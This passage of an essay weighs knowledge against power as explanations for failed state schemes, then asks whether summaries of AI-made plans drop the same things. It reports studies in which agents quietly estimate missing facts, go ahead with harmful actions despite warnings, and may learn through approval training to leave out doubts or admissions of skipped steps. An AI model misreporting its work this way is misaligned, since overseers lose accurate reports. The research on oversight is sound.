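The American aid team in South Africa knew its training was failing but could not change course. The historical schemes may have failed for a similar reason. Planners could often have learned what they needed to know, and sometimes did, but the people who suffered from their plans had no way to stop or correct them. This is the power explanation, as opposed to the knowledge explanation, which is that planners failed because they knew too little.

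### What each explanation predicts

Scott's four conditions for disaster are a legible society, high-modernist confidence, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society. Two of these are about power, and none is a lack of knowledge. He treats ignorance separately, in his argument about mētis (practical knowledge gained from experience), so people can cite him in support of either explanation.

They make different predictions when ignorance and unchecked power come apart.

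| | Knowledge explanation | Power explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Badly informed plan, people can refuse or correct it | Fails | Fails early and cheaply, or improves |
| Well-informed plan, nobody can refuse or correct it | Mostly succeeds | May still do great harm, depending on what the rulers want |

The groundnut scheme is close to the first row. Ministers in a democracy approved a badly informed plan, the opposition questioned them about it, and they gave it up, but only after four years and about £36 million. The Africans who lived on the land had no vote in Britain. The Soviet grain collections of 1932 are close to the second row, since the leaders knew that people were starving and kept taking grain.

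Both cases favour the power explanation, but some failures were due to ignorance. Early campaigns to eradicate yellow fever failed because the virus also lived in wild animals, which nobody had expected. Giving the public more power over those campaigns would not have solved that problem.

The two causes also affect each other, because power made both governments more ignorant. China's leaders sent away statisticians who could have estimated the harvest. Once Tanzania made moving compulsory, its officials could no longer learn from villages that stayed empty.

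Restraint limits the damage that ignorance can do, even when planners know no more at the start. Suppose a government plans 1,000 villages without checking for water, and a third of the sites have none. If it opens 30 villages and waits a year, it will discover the problem with about 10 villages without water, instead of about 333 if it moves everyone at once.

### Counting only failures

Scott chose cases that had failed. This is a reasonable way to test his claim that a full disaster requires an authoritarian state, because a single disaster without such a state would refute it. But it can't show how often simplified plans fail.

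A historian might find 20 disasters that all began with simplified plans. If governments approved 40 such plans, half ended in disaster, but if they approved 2,000, only 1 percent did. The historian couldn't tell which was true by studying only the 20 disasters, and would also need to know how often more detailed plans failed to judge whether simplification raised the risk.

Choosing only successes biases the sample in the opposite direction, so the three below can't establish a failure rate either. They can show whether a plan with serious omissions can succeed, and how people dealt with the omissions when it did.

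### A simple plan against smallpox

In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox. It planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of people in every area, and to find and contain outbreaks. Jones & Bartlett Learning puts the cost at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, or about $300 million in all. In 1977 Ali Maow Maalin, a cook in Merka, Somalia, became the last person known to have caught the disease naturally, according to CDC's *Smallpox at Target “Zero”*.

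A short description could capture much of what mattered because smallpox is an unusually simple disease to control. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, a chapter of a history of the campaign, explains why. A single dose of vaccine gave long protection, and the vaccine kept well in the tropics. Villagers could recognize the rash, and only people who had it passed on the infection, and only to people in close contact with them. Each round of infection took 10 to 14 days, so health workers had time to respond. Unlike yellow fever, smallpox also had no animal host, though researchers spent years confirming this.

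But planners got a lot wrong. They had no epidemiological basis for the figure of 80 percent, which was just what they thought a well-run programme could achieve. They believed that countries reported smallpox fairly well, but field investigations soon showed that health authorities were reporting no more than one case in 20. Later surveys of people's pockmarks suggested they had reported only one in 100.

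Their handbook was also weak on how to contain an outbreak. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* says that the handbook's writers had no practical experience of containment. They advised disinfecting letters by ironing each page on both sides, but did not warn that hospitals in affected countries rarely isolated smallpox patients properly. Field staff came to call these places "smallpox transmission hospitals" and found that patients were usually better off isolated at home.

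The organizers of the smallpox campaign expected to make mistakes, so they called the handbook a draft and encouraged staff to change their methods as they learned. They had little choice, since WHO could not compel any country to join the campaign or follow its plan. WHO never had more than 150 professional staff working on smallpox in any year, while as many as 150,000 people at times worked on the national programmes.

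The most important change was to rely less on mass vaccination and more on tracing outbreaks. Health workers isolated each patient, vaccinated the people nearby and looked for the source of the infection. In 1968 Sierra Leone, then the country worst affected by smallpox, began trying this approach. It had no cases left within nine months, according to the National Library of Medicine.

Staff also learned not to trust their own summaries. After the first large search for cases in India, supervisors reported that workers had covered 90 percent of villages, but separate teams checked and found that they had covered less than half. After that, independent assessors checked 5 to 20 percent of places, and workers repeated the search wherever they had covered less than 85 percent.

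Local people supplied much of what the plan lacked. Ethiopia and Somalia had few health workers, so the campaign hired temporary searchers there. The best were members of local ethnic groups who knew the land and the people. Even those who could not read did better than educated people from the cities.

The smallpox campaign is therefore evidence against a strong form of the knowledge explanation, since it began with serious errors and omissions and still succeeded. It supports the power explanation, except that democracy was not essential, since Ethiopia and Somalia had military governments when they eliminated smallpox. It seems to have mattered more that staff looked for their own mistakes and could change the plan when they found them.

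Force had mixed results. When officials forced patients into hospital, many families hid their sick relatives, which made outbreaks harder to contain. But refugee camps quickly vaccinated everyone by requiring vaccination before handing out food.

WHO's campaign against malaria, which began in 1955, makes a useful comparison. Its leaders thought they already had the methods they needed and largely abandoned research. Ten years later progress was poor and they needed new methods, but experienced researchers had moved to other fields. WHO ran both campaigns and could not compel countries in either, so coercion probably doesn't explain the different results. Malaria is also much harder to eradicate because mosquitoes carry it, so we can't attribute the whole difference to research.

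### New seeds

Scott includes the modernization of tropical farming among the failures he studies, and asks why a model that worked in the West "has so often foundered in the Third World". Yet the Green Revolution, one of the largest such efforts, was a great success by most economic measures. From the 1960s, international research centres bred high-yielding varieties of rice, wheat, maize and later other crops, and gave them to developing countries.

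Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated the effect in 90 developing countries. For each crop, they found the year when the new varieties first became available, then compared its yields with those of other crops in the same country before and after that year. Good weather or a general move to tractors would tend to raise yields of all the crops, so the comparison removes much of their effect.

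The figure for each country is an average of the effects on its crops, weighted by each crop's share of the country's production before the Green Revolution. Suppose new seeds raise rice yields by 60 percent and cassava yields by 10 percent. A country whose output was 60 percent rice and 40 percent cassava would gain 40 percent, while one with 10 percent rice and 90 percent cassava would gain 15 percent.

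Gollin and colleagues conclude that the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. They estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, GDP per person in these countries would have been 17 percent lower in 2010. The GDP estimate is less certain because it depends on comparing whole economies that differed in many other ways.

The breeders developed wheat and rice with short, stiff stalks so that the plants would put more of their energy into grain and not fall over when heavily fertilized. These varieties worked very well on irrigated land in Asia but at first did little for farmers who relied on cassava, sorghum or millet, as many did in Africa. An average gain of 44 percent doesn't show this difference.

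National researchers adapted the Green Revolution's seeds to local conditions, and farmers sold and shared them among themselves. Farmers could also go back to their old seeds if the new ones did badly. By the late 1970s, the new wheat covered about two thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan. So the Green Revolution met the conditions for success under both explanations, since it drew on local knowledge and farmers could generally refuse it. But farmers could judge a seed's harvest much more easily than its effects on soil and groundwater, and GDP doesn't count losses of either.

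The economist Deepak Lal thinks Scott missed a simpler reason why intensive farming spread slowly in Africa. In a review for the Independent Institute, he cites Ester Boserup's work connecting intensive methods with dense populations. Where land is plentiful, a farmer can clear a new field instead of working harder on the old one. If this is right, some farming schemes failed because they offered farmers methods they had little reason to want. Planners could have learned this by asking the farmers or by letting them refuse.

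### Straight streets

A street grid leaves even more to other people. New York's 1811 plan for most of Manhattan set out the streets, but landowners largely decided what to build. Twenty of the grid's short blocks make about a mile, so a stranger at 14th Street can work out that 54th Street is about two miles away. The grid's value is hard to measure because nobody can observe Manhattan without it, but the city has kept it for two centuries while replacing most of its buildings.

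A planner who specifies only the streets has less to get wrong, and owners can correct a bad guess about shops one building at a time. Lúcio Costa specified much more in Brasília, including where people would shop and how tall their homes should be.

Surveyors also divided the American Midwest into squares. The political theorist Jacob Levy points out that this grid came from government projects to take land from Native Americans and resettle it. The grid may have served the new owners well, but the previous inhabitants had no power to refuse it.

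### Success for whom?

In the same letter about Scott's work, Levy argues that planners who lack information reshape society until they know enough for their administrative purposes, and that they often succeed. Scott gives an example, also published in Cato Unbound. Dutch officials in Batavia, now Jakarta, classified some residents as "Chinese", although these people did not call themselves that and their customs blended into those around them. The officials gave them separate courts, schools and headmen, and after about 60 years the category had become a real identity.

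Levy's point helps explain why Soviet collective farms could be good for collecting grain but bad for growing it. Reorganizing farms could make them easier for officials to count, but it did not teach anyone to farm. The knowledge explanation therefore works better for harvests than for taxes, where a state can often change people to fit its records.

Some plans meet their own goals because they require little knowledge of the people nearby. *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (Ferguson 2005) disputes Scott's claim that global companies standardize the world as states do. Its main example is Angola, which in the early 2000s produced about a million barrels of oil a day, almost all offshore. The government received about $5 billion a year, but the country ranked 161st of 173 on the United Nations' human development index. Foreign oil workers lived in a walled compound surrounded by land mines and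 travelled to and from the airport by helicopter.

In earlier decades, mining companies in Zambia had built whole towns, with schools and hospitals, for about a hundred thousand workers. The oil companies in Angola did not need such towns. In 2010, Scott repeated his claim about capitalism and added that the need for profit makes companies' view of the world even narrower than the German foresters'. This is compatible with Ferguson's evidence, but it doesn't answer his objection that companies often skip over a place instead of standardizing it. Like the losses of the German peasants, the neglect of ordinary Angolans harmed people but not the plan, so it does not support the omission claim.

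The economist Donald Boudreaux, another contributor to the exchange, emphasizes what people gain from standard information. American lenders use Social Security numbers, which the government created to run its pension system, to find out whether a stranger repays debts. He accepts that rulers can use such information to control people, but notes that subjects were not generally free when states knew little about them.

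The power explanation has to cover local landlords as well as central planners, and sometimes a better-informed state restrains the landlords. DeLong's reply to Scott gives an example from the sixth century, when the Roman emperor Justinian complained that landowners were hiring away his soldiers for private use. One great landowner, Flavius Apion, also headed part of the emperor's administration. His tenant Anoup, whose cattle had died, wrote to him begging for mercy and called himself a slave, although he was legally free. Justinian knew too little about the countryside to protect people like Anoup.

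Other critics question whether a scheme has a single author whose ignorance could explain its failure. Herzfeld (2005), in *Political optics and the occlusion of intimate knowledge*, argues that Scott underestimates how much officials change schemes by colluding with local people. In *Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes*, Li wants to ask what schemes do, including their messy and contradictory effects, as well as why they fail. If they are right, a historian who compares the approved plan with the final result may blame the plan for things people added or changed along the way.

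### Did the omissions cause the failures?

The table applies the three conditions from the first section for blaming a failure on an omission. A "yes" in the third column counts against blaming the omission.

| Missing knowledge | Did anyone have it in time? | Did it reach the people in charge? | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which German sites suited spruce | In part | General warnings did | Yes, it could have reduced losses |
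| Where Brasília's builders would live | Anyone could have made a rough estimate | The jury noticed that satellite towns were possible | Probably, if officials had built cheap homes near the centre |
| Hunger in the Soviet countryside, 1932 | Yes | Yes | Only if leaders had acted on it |
| What sparrows eat | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Mao had listened |
| China's true harvest in 1959 | Villagers knew their own | Not reliably | Yes, if the government had then taken less grain |
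| Drought at Kongwa | Yes | Uncertain | Not enough to save the scheme |
| Which Tanzanian village sites were poor | Farmers often knew | Often not, it seems | Yes, but people would still have had to move |

The Chinese harvest comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and it also has the best data. But no plan written in advance could have included the harvest. The government needed faster, more honest reports and the willingness to believe them.

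The Tanzanian villages are the best example of knowledge that plans could have included but apparently often didn't. Even with better sites, though, the moves would not have been voluntary.

The record supports the claim that particular omissions made particular schemes worse, sometimes much worse, but not the general claim that omissions caused the failures. The power explanation better explains why leaders continued after hearing bad news, but it too rests largely on cases that people remember because they went wrong. A fairer test would start with all the large plans that several governments approved in, say, 1950. Researchers would record what each plan's description left out and who could refuse the plan, and only then look up how it turned out.

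## Do summaries of AI-made plans leave out the same things?

Historians can only partly reconstruct what the planners of Brasília or the groundnut scheme considered and then left out. An AI agent usually produces a written record as it works, so researchers can compare that record with the summary a person approves. The reasoning a model writes down may differ from the process that produced its answer, but the record is still far more detailed than a White Paper.

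### From the full working to one number

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people give a small planning problem to an agent in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that can browse the web. The agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and expected to visit four times in a year.

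Magentic-UI shows the agent's work at several levels of detail. Before the agent starts, the user sees a short list of planned steps and can edit it. The agent then takes a long series of actions, each with a line of text, and the system saves screenshots. The system condenses each group of actions into a summary and the whole run into a final answer.

Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed. Three users noticed that prices changed from day to day, but they disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Only two users noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State.

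Invented prices show how much such an assumption can matter. If passes for the family cost $300, an adult ticket costs $40, a child's ticket costs $30 and the toddler gets in free, four visits cost $440 and the passes save $140. If residents pay $30 per adult and $20 per child, four visits cost $320 and the passes save $20. A user who sees only "you will save $140" cannot tell that the saving depends on where the family lives.

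Checking the plan in advance would not have revealed the guess about the child's ticket. A plan to find the prices and compare the totals is sensible, and the agent guessed only when it couldn't find one of the prices. A plan approved before the work starts can't describe choices that come up later, though it can include an instruction to stop and ask.

### Three sources of omission

A fact can be missing from the page a person approves for three reasons:

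- The system never had the knowledge. The aquarium agent had no information about where the family lived.
- The system had the knowledge and used it, but the summary dropped it. An agent may record that it estimated a price and then report only the total.
- Training on human approval rewarded summaries that please. If people prefer confident answers, a model can learn to leave out its doubts.

An AI's omissions closely resemble those of the historical planners only when the AI lacks the knowledge itself, as the planners did, having never farmed at Kongwa or lived in the villages they moved. A longer summary doesn't help in that case, because the AI has nothing more to put in it.

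A sound plan may look arbitrary when its summary leaves out a fact the system relied on. Suppose an agent planning a farm at Kongwa finds that the soil sets hard in the dry season, so it schedules the ploughing for the rains. If the summary gives the date without the reason, an approver in a hurry may move the ploughing two months earlier. A harmful plan may also look safe if the summary lists the benefits but omits a serious harm the agent found.

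Researchers can partly tell these sources apart by checking the agent's working. If a fact is missing there, the system probably never had it, but if it is missing only from the summary, it was lost at a later step. To find out whether training on approval caused the loss, researchers would have to compare summaries by the same model before and after that training.

### What never reaches the system

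Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that practical knowledge casts only "scant shadows" into the digital records from which AI models learn. She describes a chemical plant that installed a central control room where staff could monitor data from the whole site. The room gave them less control than they expected, because experienced operators used to notice problems as they walked around, from a new smell, a changed sound or a whiff of oil, and they missed these signs when they sat in the control room.

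Shaw also reports on several recent attempts to use AI to work out a program's design from its code. The tools largely recovered the program's parts and how they interact, but mostly failed to recover the ideas behind the design. This counts against a simple version of the omission claim, since the tools could find interactions recorded in the code. They had more trouble with reasons that the programmers had never written down.

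*DOCKET* (2026) finds a similar gap in comments on proposed US regulations, which agencies must invite from the public. Companies write mainly about costs, unions about safety and law firms about an agency's legal authority. In comments written by language models, 60 percent of the claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent in comments by people. Claims based on experience fell to 0.8 percent. An agency that used models in place of the public would lose much of the local knowledge it seeks from comments.

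Sometimes the knowledge is available and the agent doesn't look for it. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents computer tasks that would harm someone, and put the fact that revealed the harm on a page or in an e-mail. When the fact was in an e-mail that agents didn't need to open for the task, they opened it in at most 6 percent of runs, and more than 90 percent of runs ended in the harmful action. Agents opened the e-mail in nine runs and stopped in eight of them.

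When the fact was on a page that the agent had to visit, the results were better but still poor. A DeepSeek model always loaded the page before deciding, yet between 39 and 87 percent of its runs ended in harm, depending on where the fact was. In those harmful runs, the agent went ahead despite the warning, as Mao did with the sparrows. *SEAM* concludes that seeing the evidence was not the main difficulty.

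### What summaries of science drop

The best evidence on what machine-written summaries drop comes from summaries of scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten models write 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from leading journals, then checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than the original. They counted three kinds of change: dropping a limit on whom a result applies to, changing a finding from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

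In one example, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. The model Llama 3.3 described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, leaving out the dose, the comparison with a placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

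The summary's omission of the 26 weeks is the closest thing here to a missing slow variable. The original abstract doesn't cover what happens after two years, but it includes the time limit that would lead a reader to ask.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of several models' summaries of them, have a broad conclusion. For the summaries in the last column, the researchers explicitly told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

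| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that specialists had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists', which did not differ measurably from the articles in this respect.

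Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude models because the models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew only one fewer broad conclusion than ChatGPT-4.5 (40 versus 41), whose difference from the originals was statistically significant. The measure is also strict enough to count a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which would rarely mislead a doctor. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models make the same mistake.

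### Rare opinions in a large consultation

An official who receives hundreds of thousands of comments on a proposal has reason to let a model summarize them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether such summaries cover unusual views. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each respondent whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Eighteen models then summarized the opinions.

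The summaries represented people who thought they were in a minority less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. At its largest, the tariff gap was about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was about 0.07. When the researchers instead used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups had a gap of 0.002 at most, so small group size alone doesn't explain the result.

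A trained model did the scoring, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). Many rare opinions also don't matter to a decision. One person in the study used AI for help with fermenting kombucha, and a government can leave that out of a report on AI policy. But a comment from the one villager in a thousand who knows that a proposed site has no water in August is also rare, and a summary that focuses on common themes is likely to drop it.

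None of these studies directly tests whether summaries of AI-made plans tend to drop interactions and slow effects. Such a test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could write plans whose full working mentions four equally large drawbacks: an ordinary expense, a local condition, an interaction and a slow effect. They could then ask several models for one-page summaries and count how often each drawback appeared. If the omission claim is right, the ordinary expense would appear most often. If all four appeared equally often, any omissions would not fit the pattern that Scott's cases suggest.

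### Do models learn to please their approvers?

Developers often train models by showing people two answers, asking which is better, and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. Suppose an agent can summarise a farm plan with or without a sentence disclosing that nobody has tested the soil. If reviewers approve 80 percent of plans when the summary omits that sentence and 60 percent when it includes it, training on approval will favour leaving it out, even if no reviewer wants a misleading summary.

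Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this kind of training helps explain their results, because raters may prefer confident and widely applicable answers to hedged ones. They did not test this, but they cite studies in which training on human feedback often made models express unwarranted confidence or hedge less. They also point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models, but one model is very weak evidence.

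Penalizing a model for what it admits could have a similar effect. Suppose an agent plans a farm without rainfall records because it could not open the file, and it says so in its report. If trainers mark down every report in which the agent admits skipping a step, it can score better either by completing the step or by leaving out the admission. Someone who reads only the reports would see fewer skipped steps either way.

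### What people notice when they approve a plan

A good summary is of little use if the approver accepts any plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking travel. The agent wrote a plan for each task; three plans were correct and three had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans before they ran. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

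Most participants trusted the flawed plans. Depending on the task and the group, 3 to 27 percent distrusted them, while 75 to 97 percent trusted the good ones. On average, participants judged half of the plans correctly, the same score they would have gotten by trusting every plan without reading it.

Letting people edit the plans helped only a little. In the worst plan, one step contained two transactions, and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to use this plan as written got the right result, and almost 90 percent of those who could edit it also failed. Editing also made the three good plans slightly worse on average.

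These figures somewhat overstate how misplaced the participants' trust was. One of the flawed plans produced the right result 78 percent of the time when the agent ran it without help, so participants could reasonably expect it to work. The agent also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A better model would write fewer flawed plans, but people who see fewer mistakes may check less carefully.

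In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to make people think harder about plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-made plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans had an error, and one of these, for reorganizing a city council's minutes, lacked an essential step. Some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both sets, and some neither.

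The questions about assumptions did most to stop people from accepting flawed work, and they did not make the task feel harder, though participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. But GPT-4o wrote the questions about assumptions, so they could cover only assumptions a model could state. The study was also not designed to compare kinds of error, so it can't show whether people overlook a missing step more often than a wrong one, as we would expect if the omission claim were true.

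The form of a summary may also matter. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary. People recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The samples are small (65 percent is 15 of 23 judgements), and each kind of summary was used for different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

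People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a particular danger with plans, since a plan describes a process. Participants liked the list of assumptions partly because it included what the agent had failed to find. But when the researchers built a new interface around such a list and tested it on 12 people, the users found errors faster without becoming meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old interface.

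In a study of finished code, confidence was also a poor guide to whether programmers had caught a mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed 43 of 71 of these mistakes. In 79 percent of those misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

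A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers caught a hidden mistake half the time when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 case out of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups were small, but a person who approves many good plans in a row may also become less careful.

Giving approvers the agent's full record does not solve the problem. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip or give up on the reasoning that agents display because there is too much of it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people trying to follow an agent's written plan and its actions side by side often missed actions as they looked from one to the other. The record can also be wrong. In a small study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was describing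 one action and carrying out another.

### Can AI collect what the planners lacked?

So far, the comparison with Scott's planners has assumed that AI systems lack local knowledge much as officials did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could change this by recording local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads. They think this ability, along with AI's capacity to process far more information than a head office could before, weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot.

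On this view, several of the historical omissions look easier to fix. A system that could search the scattered warnings about drought at Kongwa might have listed them beside the acreage figures. Software could also help a government ask every family in a district about water and soil, which would have been very expensive in Tanzania in 1973.

A sensor could detect even the oil that operators at Shaw's chemical plant smelled in the air, but someone would first have to learn from them that the smell mattered. The hard part may be finding out what to record, as with the nurses who recognized infections in newborn babies.

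*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that large organizations have relied on numbers because nobody could read a detailed written account of every case. Language models can read and write such accounts in large numbers, so an official might no longer have to reduce a village to its acreage and population. The paper lists preserving context as a remaining challenge, and the evidence on summaries supports this. If a model reads 10,000 detailed accounts and an official reads only a one-page summary of them, the summary can still leave out the context.

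*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, is much more pessimistic. It argues that software repeats the simplifications Scott described, but faster and in more places. A delivery app, for example, can list a restaurant that doesn't exist, because the app needs only a menu and a source of food. Most relevant here, the essay warns that people now let machines do the work of making the world legible. The result may be legible to another program but not to the person in charge. That person may also have no one to ask how it was produced, whereas a Prussian official could have asked the forester who filled in the table.

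The essay predicts that better algorithms will not rescue such systems, because the whole way of thinking is wrong. Its examples don't support so strong a claim, which is also hard to reconcile with the smallpox campaign's success using a simple plan and constant checks. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, take a more moderate position. They imagine a state using AI to design taxes that reduce inequality. They think it could work, but would sacrifice other political values that the system was not told to pursue. But the state would have to spell out its goal, and citizens could then debate it.

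Recording local knowledge also affects who has power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. They warn that economic centralization can lead to political centralization, though they also discuss conditions that favour keeping decisions local. Goldfarb, responding to their paper in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, says they are right to raise the possibility. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) similarly argued that earlier information technology spreads useful knowledge but also makes authority easier to concentrate, which can encourage corruption or even totalitarianism.

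If the power explanation of the historical failures is right, this is a serious drawback. A government with excellent data on village water supplies could choose better sites, but it could also find the families who had gone back to their old land. People who expect this have a reason to keep quiet or lie, as some local leaders in China did about their harvests. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that centralization can weaken people's incentives to develop their skills, much as in Stein's model of loan officers. The central system would then have less local knowledge to record.

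## Which ways of approving plans bring the missing knowledge back?

An approver can improve plans by changing how approval works, as well as by collecting more local knowledge at the centre. Near the end of his book, Scott gives four rules of thumb that might make development plans less prone to disaster. All four assume that the plan is incomplete, and each suits a different kind of missing knowledge.

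- Take small steps. Planners make a small change, watch what happens and then plan the next one. This uncovers unrecorded facts, such as a site without water, and interactions that show up quickly.
- Favour reversibility. Planners prefer changes that people can undo, so an unknown fact or a slow interaction does less harm when someone finally discovers it. Scott quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who advised anyone tinkering with nature to "keep all the parts".
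- Plan on surprises. Planners choose the design that copes with the widest range of events, for example by preparing land so that it can grow several crops. This also helps with unknown facts, which no reviewer can supply.
- Plan on human inventiveness. Planners assume that people who join the scheme later will know how to improve it. This makes room for unspoken skill.

Scott found very few planners who reason this way. One exception was Yale's health clinic, which advised people in a leaflet to eat as varied a diet as possible because researchers had recently discovered several essential nutrients and would probably discover more.

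The rules don't suit every scheme. Half a railway carries no groundnuts, for example, and a dam is hard to undo.

### Pilots and staged approval

In staged approval, the approver pays for a small part of a scheme, decides in advance what results would stop it, and approves the next part only after seeing how the last one turned out. The first stage is usually a pilot.

A pilot can reveal a common problem with few sites. If one site in five has no water, a pilot at 20 randomly chosen sites has a 99 percent chance of including a dry one. If the problem affects one site in fifty, the chance is only 33 percent. These odds hold only if the sites are chosen at random, and managers who want a scheme to continue have a reason to start with the best sites.

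Adding sites to a pilot does not make it more likely to reveal a danger that strikes everywhere at once. Where drought comes one year in seven, a one-year pilot has a 14 percent chance of including a drought, whether it has 20 sites or 200. Some interactions appear only at full scale, so scattered plots of spruce will not show how beetles spread through an unbroken forest. No approver can wait long enough for a pilot to show what several crops of spruce do to the soil.

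AI may make some pilots cheaper. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that simulates the participants in a behavioural experiment so researchers can correct the design before running it. For one study, the system reported 82 structural errors and 20 missed opportunities, while a Claude model that only read the design reported 34 and 10. A pilot with six human participants cost $200 and produced 103 criticisms of particular questions, but no missed opportunities. These are counts of reported problems, so a higher number is not necessarily better. Simulated villagers also can't report that a field floods unless the model already has that information.

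### Local review and elite capture

Farmers near a site may already know what a pilot would take a year to discover. In local review, officials show them the plan, record their objections and, in the strongest version, let them refuse it. The right to refuse is useful partly because people can use it even when they can't explain what is wrong with the plan.

What each group can refuse matters a great deal. Suppose 100 villages decide independently, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If any village can veto the whole scheme, the scheme has a 0.6 percent chance of going ahead. If each village can only keep its own land out, the scheme loses about five villages.

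The main objection to local review is that powerful residents may take it over. In *Localizing Development* (2013), Mansuri and Rao reviewed almost 500 studies of participation and decentralization for the World Bank. They found that participants tended to be richer, better educated, male and politically connected, and that spending usually followed the preferences of elites. Elite control was worse in remote, poor and unequal places with low literacy, which are often the places a distant approver knows least about.

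Consultation can also produce misleading answers. In the few studies that measured facilitators' influence, they strongly affected what villagers said they wanted, because villagers often gave the answers they thought the facilitators wanted to hear. Satisfaction doesn't show that officials listened either, since people were happier with decisions they had taken part in even when their participation changed nothing.

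Still, community involvement modestly improved the quality of local infrastructure, at least where the agencies in charge supervised construction closely. Mansuri and Rao conclude that local leaders use their better information to help the disadvantaged only where people can hold them to account. Local review therefore seems to increase the need for a capable central government. But central agencies sometimes overlook local conditions too. The World Bank's project documents were strikingly similar across very different countries, and staff had often copied passages from one document to another.

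Randomized trials have had mixed results. In Kenya, an environmental organization urged people to attend a local government planning meeting. Attendance rose considerably, but the government was no more likely to adopt the projects citizens had requested (Sheely 2015). In Sierra Leone, *Chief for a Day* compared committees of local elites with committees of randomly chosen villagers. The elites took few if any resources for themselves and managed the projects better. This is reassuring about their honesty, but elites could choose a project that suits them and still manage it well.

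Participation also takes time. In *Radical Decentralization*, Casey (2018) reviewed trials of seven programmes that gave communities money and control over how to spend it. The programmes delivered public goods and modest economic gains at low cost, often in very difficult places, but there was little sign that they gave poor people lasting influence. One programme in Sierra Leone spent 63 cents promoting inclusive decisions for every dollar it gave to villages. Casey compares participation to a tax on poor people's time, and warns that quotas for the poorest make the tax more regressive.

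### Leaving decisions open

Some skills can't be written down for an approver, so the plan has to let field staff use them. The approver can set the goal, the budget and a few limits, and let field staff decide the rest. Honig found that aid agencies with more of this freedom coped better in unpredictable countries.

Scott describes two East German factories that each depended heavily on two employees with modest official positions. One improvised repairs to keep old machines running, and the other drove around the country trading soap powder, wine and other goods for spare parts. The official staffing plan provided for neither role. But the employee who improvised repairs also disguised flaws in the products. An official who looked only at production figures could not have told the useful improvisation from the concealment, because both helped the factory meet its quota.

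This is the main drawback of discretion. The centre can reduce it by sending people to learn what field staff and farmers have worked out for themselves. In nineteenth-century Japan, teams of three technicians studied farmers' innovations and then tried to perfect them in the laboratory.

### Layered and competing summaries

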